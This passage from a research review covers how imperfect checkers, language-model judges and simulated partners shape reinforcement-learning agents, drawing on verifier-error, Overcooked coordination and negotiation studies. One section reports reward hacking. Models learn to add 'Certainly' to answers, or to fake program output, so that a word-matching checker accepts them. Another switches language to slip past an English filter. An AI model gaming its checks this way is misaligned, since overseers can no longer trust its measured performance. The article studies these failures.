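Recent tests of the asymmetry come mostly from training language models on mathematics and programming, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. If the checker's errors are random, the two kinds turn out to be nearly interchangeable. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a simplified model the direction of learning depends only on

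J = (share of good answers accepted) − (share of bad answers accepted).

A checker's J is the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. A checker that accepts 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has a J of 0.4, and so does one that accepts 40% of good answers and no bad ones. If J is positive, errors slow learning, but the model eventually gets as good as it would without them. If J is 0, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

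Their programming experiments confirmed the change of direction at zero but also showed a small asymmetry. With J at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most of the errors were missed rewards and 14.6% when most were false ones, compared with 20.8% without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests combinations of error rates from 5% to 50%. In the ten pairs of settings that swap the two rates, the setting with more missed rewards did better in six, the one with more false rewards did better in three, and one pair tied. The average difference is about half a point out of 100, most settings were run only once, and the paper warns against drawing a general preference from the result.

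False rewards can do more harm when they follow a pattern that the model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of otherwise normal reasoning. Every answer then earned a reward, and learning stalled at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote something like a program and made up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

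Missed rewards with an equally strong pattern did much less harm. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. One model switched to Chinese and went on learning arithmetic. The other filled its answers with repeated English words, which the language detector somehow failed to classify as English. But Egashira and colleagues add that if a checker rejects every answer in a whole subject, the model can't learn that subject at all.

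The number of errors did not reliably predict the damage. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low made learning stall. One that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but gave worse results, probably because it taught the model to aim to one side of the correct answer.

By this account, ELLM's confusion of trees with grass is closer to "Certainly" than to "python". The agent can trigger the false reward at any time, but chopping trees is useful anyway, and the once-per-episode filter limits how much reward it can collect. A reward for falling off a cliff is closer to "python".

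A judge's errors are also more likely than a simple rule's to be false rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that rules that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one mathematics test, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, and nearly all the training studies in the survey used Qwen models. Missed rewards can also do harm. In one study, correcting a rule's mistaken rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

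Both errors occur in robotics. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built to judge progress in physical tasks, gave a robot 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer and overrated other attempts that had failed.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases a training rule on this imbalance. When a language model checked its own answers, nearly all of those it rejected were wrong, but so were a fair number of those it accepted. The method therefore counts a rejection as evidence of a mistake and an acceptance only as a failure to find one.

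## From simulated partners to people

A false reward in Crafter only wastes the agent's training time. Negotiations and shared tasks also involve a partner, so the value of a test depends on whether that partner is a person or a simulation.

### Four kinds of evidence

**Self-play**, in which an agent plays with the partner it trained alongside, shows whether the pair can do the task, but not whether either could do it with anyone else. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model plays both characters in Sotopia, GPT-5 scores each of them at the end, and a GPT-5 model also does the final evaluation. A habit that works with a copy of the model and earns high scores from GPT-5 would therefore be hard to notice.

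**A fixed or simulated partner** is a separate program, such as Bob in DealOrNoDeal. A good score shows that the agent can handle that program. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well such results carry over to people. They used 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The service agent stayed the same, and either a language model or one of 451 people played the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

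The simulated customers made the job easier. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once, and when something went wrong they tried another approach, whereas a person might complain. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers. Telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave made some of its habits more lifelike but lowered its overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

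Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of simulator changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested three existing sets of checks for simulated users. None detected a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others, even though this bias changed the agents' ranking.

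**People rating transcripts** can say whether an agent comes across as stubborn or considerate, which helps to catch a judge's mistakes. But they have nothing at stake and can't reply to the agent. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated conversations they had taken part in. GPT-5.1, rating the same conversations, overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale. The study had no human raters who only read the transcripts, so some of this gap may come from reading a conversation instead of having it.

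People playing live can adapt to the agent, misunderstand it, lose patience or walk away, and only live tests show how they respond. The results still depend on who takes part and what they have at stake. In Zhou and colleagues' study, for example, the customers were playing a role and had no real flight at stake.

The table shows which kinds of evidence the main studies with partners provide.

| Study | Training signal | Self-play | Fixed or simulated partner | People rating transcripts | People playing live |
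|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, DealOrNoDeal | Verdict | – | Yes | 10 users | – |
| Yu and colleagues, Sotopia | Judge's scores for utterances | – | Yes | 4 annotators | – |
| Liu and colleagues, haggling | Share of the surplus | – | Yes | – | – |
| Hu and Sadigh, Hanabi | Game score and an instruction | Yes | Yes | – | 10 people |
| Lewis and colleagues, DealOrNoDeal | Points | – | Yes | – | Yes |

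Neither of the two agents tested live with people learned from a judge. Lewis and colleagues' agent outperformed an agent trained by imitation when facing a program, but not when facing people.

### Overcooked and unfamiliar partners

Much of the live testing of cooperative agents uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put or interact with whatever is in front of it.

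There are five standard kitchens. In Cramped Room the cooks easily block each other, while in Forced Coordination they work on separate sides and must pass items over a counter. Counter Circuit is a long loop around a central counter. A cook can carry each onion around the loop, which works with any partner but is slow, or leave it on the counter for the other cook to collect. The second plan is faster but fails if the other cook ignores the onions.

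*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. Researchers often estimate it with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that agents often do poorly in cross-play because their partners lead them into situations they never saw in training. This looks like a clash of conventions, but it can happen even when an agent could in principle understand its partner's plan.

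A variant of the cat-and-dog guessing game illustrates this. Alice signals by pressing one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The wiring ensures that the number is even for one animal and odd for the other, whichever button she presses, so Bob can always work out the animal without any agreement about buttons. Yet a Bob trained with one Alice failed with others because he had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used.

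To test the idea in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play from unusual starting points. To create these starting points, they had the agents play with one another and saved every tenth state, then began later training episodes from the saved states. No agent learned while playing with a different one.

| Average score | Ordinary, own copy | Ordinary, cross-play | Unusual starts, own copy | Unusual starts, cross-play |
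|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens posed no problem to begin with. In Forced Coordination, the new starting points almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play. In the other two kitchens, they more than doubled the cross-play score, though gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. The test slightly favored the new starting points, because the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as partners.

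Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination. A high score with strangers mostly shows that an agent copes with unfamiliar situations. That ability is useful in a kitchen shared with a person, who may leave plates on several counters and bring the agent to a standstill. But the score is little evidence that the agent can work out what a partner means by a signal.

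Their new version of the game hides the recipe from one of the cooks, so the other cook has to communicate it. In one kitchen, the cooks must develop a signal as they play, using only the feedback on each delivery. Self-play agents there scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with others, since wrong dishes lose points. The unusual starting points raised the score with other partners only to −55.

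### Reward programs for a team

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) have a language model write reward programs for Overcooked. The model receives a description of the task and of the information that the game provides. It writes four programs, each of which gives the two cooks extra rewards for intermediate steps. Cook i then receives

r + λsᵢ,

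where r is the game's own reward, sᵢ is the extra reward for that cook and λ is a fixed weight.

A checker rejects programs that crash, behave randomly or give unlimited reward. The researchers train a new pair of cooks from scratch with each remaining program and rank the programs only by the game's own score. The language model then receives the results and writes four more programs. A program that rewarded a cook for repeatedly picking up plates might produce a very high total reward, but it would rank low because its cooks would serve little soup.

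| Soups per episode | Game's reward only | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.65 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

(The paper prints 0.15 for the first figure in Coordination Ring. The average score of 13, at 20 points a soup, implies 0.65, which also fits the "nearly 12-fold" improvement that the text describes.)

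The gains are largest where cooks trained with only the game's reward hardly ever finish a soup. This is the sparse-reward problem again, and any sensible reward for intermediate steps should help. The Overcooked software used in some other studies already includes hand-written rewards of this kind, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot and 5 for picking up a finished soup. Urgun and Gungor did not compare their programs with such rewards, so it is unclear how much the language model added.

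They also measured how the cooks worked together, and included the results in the feedback to the language model:

- *Payoff imbalance* is the difference between the two cooks' total extra rewards, divided by the sum of their sizes. If one cook gets 9 and the other gets 1, it is 0.8. It fell substantially in Forced Coordination, where both cooks have to learn their half of each handover.
- *Incentive alignment* is the correlation between the two cooks' extra rewards from step to step. It rose in the other three kitchens.
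- *Action coupling* measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. It rose in all four.

Scores rose with action coupling, but tighter coupling doesn't show that agents can work with new partners. Two cooks who follow a rigid private routine are also tightly coupled, yet they couldn't work with anyone who didn't know the routine. Urgun and Gungor tested each pair only together and report no games with unfamiliar agents or people, so their results belong with the self-play evidence.

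### Cooks that people have worked with

Several methods that use no language model in the reward have gone further. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent partly with copies of itself and partly with partners that have learned to avoid certain states. These partners lose reward as they come close to a "blocked" state, such as standing in a particular corridor, so they find another way to do the task. The agent earns only the ordinary reward. The method gradually stops blocking states that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate, because the agent learns very little from a partner that can't make soup.

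In Counter Circuit, the agent scored 168 in cross-play, compared with 107 for the best of six other methods and 38 for a version trained without the blocked partners. In Coordination Ring, it scored 316 and the next best method scored 175. Gessler and colleagues say much of this improvement probably comes from the agent seeing more of the kitchen.

Forty participants each played 35 one-minute games with the agents, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens. It also bumped into people least often per soup, and participants rated it highest for teamwork. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

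In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette et al. (2025) argue that people coordinate by thinking in tasks, such as "fetch an onion", rather than in single steps. Their agent has a manager, which chooses among 12 such tasks and learns from the soups served, and a worker, which carries out the chosen task. The worker earns 1 for completing the right task and −1 otherwise, so it has no reason to learn odd habits that depend on where its training partner stands.

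The researchers compared this design with two standard agents in separate studies, with 47 and 24 participants. Each person played one 80-second round with each of the two agents in their study, in every kitchen. Teams with the new agents scored at least 18% more. Participants also found the new agents easier to understand, and preferred them 58% of the time in the first study and 65% in the second.

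Agents that had trained with an imitation of human players generally scored lower than agents that had trained with a varied group of programs, yet people rated them better on every question. Different people took part in the two studies, which could partly explain the difference in ratings. Still, a reward that counts only soups would favour the agents that people liked less.

Tests with simulated partners can also favor a different agent than tests with people do. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had a language model write an agent's policy as a set of if-then rules. In the full version, the rules predict what the partner will do and use the prediction to choose an action. A simpler version makes the prediction only while the language model is writing the rules. The simpler version scored higher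 with AI partners in six of ten combinations of kitchen and role, but the full version had the highest average with people in all five kitchens. Many of the differences with AI partners were small, but a researcher who relied on them could easily have discarded the version that worked better with people.

Live tests on this scale are no longer unusual. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds each. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people did the same and then rated whether each agent was frustrating or got in their way.

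### A judge's reward and 201 writers

A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards on negotiation, social dialogue and Overcooked found no study in which an agent trained on a language model's verdicts or scores negotiated with live people. The search did not cover news or other websites. People have negotiated with language models in other experiments. In *PieArena*, for example, students completed 89 sessions as sellers against a buyer agent, and 92% ended in a deal, but the description of that study includes no mention of training on a judge's rewards.

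The closest match is a writing assistant. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained it for *CollabLLM*, starting from Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted an assistant that asks useful questions instead of guessing what the user means. An ordinary reward for each reply discourages this, because a question delivers nothing by itself. They therefore have a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns, then score the conversation as a whole:

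reward = task score − length penalty + judge's score.

For documents, the task score measures how closely the text resembles an article that the simulated user has in mind. The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. The judge, another language model, rates from 0 to 1 how engaging the conversation is. A reply's reward is the average over several simulated continuations, so a question that leads to a better draft earns a higher reward.

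The researchers then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked for at least eight turns with one of three unnamed assistants: the trained model, the original model, or the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. About 64% of its users found it highly engaging, versus 43% for the original.

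So an agent trained with a judge and a simulated user can still be better for real people. The judge's contribution is unknown because the judge supplied only one of the reward's three parts and people did not try a version trained without it. The writers and the assistant also had the same goal, a good document, so the result doesn't predict how people would respond to an agent trained to beat them.

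### Whose wishes does the reward contain?

In Overcooked and in document writing, the agent interacts with the person it is supposed to help. In a negotiation, it is supposed to help one person while interacting with another whose interests differ, and usually only one of them has written the prompt.

A user who asks for a stubborn agent accepts the risk of ending up without a deal, but the person negotiating with it faces the same risk without having agreed to it. When the stubborn Alice in Kwon and colleagues' work failed to reach a deal, Bob also got nothing, but his loss did not lower her reward.

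One remedy is to give the partner's gain some weight. Let u be the user's gain, v the partner's gain and w a weight between 0 and 1, and reward the agent with u + wv. In the earlier haggling example, with a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a deal always produces $20 in total. Then v = 20 − u, and the reward becomes

(1 − w)u + 20w.

If w is below 1, this still increases with u, so the best price for the agent is still the lowest one the seller will accept. However, the weight makes the agent less likely to risk a refusal for a lower price. Suppose the seller will certainly accept $40 but may refuse $32.

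| | Reward for a deal at $32 | Reward for a deal at $40 | Chance of acceptance needed to prefer $32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| w = 0.5 | 19 | 15 | 79% |

Giving weight to the partner's gain thus protects the seller from failed talks more than from a bad price. A user who wants the two sides to share the surplus has to reward sharing directly, for example by using the product of their gains as the reward. That product is highest at a price of $40, where each side gains $10.

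Feelings are harder to include in a reward than money. *SocialRL* (2026) has a judge score both whether the agent achieved its goal and how its relationship with the other character changed. This at least penalizes pushiness. But language models play the other characters, and if they are as forgiving as the simulated customers, pushiness will damage the relationship less in training than it would with a person. The judge may underestimate the damage too, since GPT-5.1 also overestimated how willing people would be to use the service agent again.

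A judge can reward behavior that annoys a human partner. In Wu and colleagues' simulated document tasks, telling the original model to ask questions raised the judge's interactivity rating from 0.46 to 0.62. One person who used this version complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over", and the reported time savings imply that people took about 6% longer with it than with the original model. Others liked being asked for feedback, so the judge was not simply wrong, but its score did not distinguish helpful questions from tiresome ones.

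Even the user's side involves more than a prompt written in advance. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies negotiations in which a simulated user can guide the agent at the start, answer its questions during the talks and refuse the final deal. Such a user can notice that they are about to lose a deal through stubbornness and change their mind. The other party has no similar influence over the agent in this setup.

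Cooperative games can offer the partner that influence. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people playing Overcooked with an agent choose whether to encourage or discourage specific actions by it: delivering dishes, putting onions in the pot or plating the soup. The agent's training added separate rewards for these actions to the shared reward for each delivery. Someone who enjoys serving can leave the onions to the agent without either of them being worse off.

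A seller can't have the same control over a buyer's agent, because the seller would naturally set it to "push-over". The seller can still refuse a deal, as people often did with Lewis and colleagues' points-trained agent. But an agent learns to expect refusals only if its training partner refuses about as readily as a person would.
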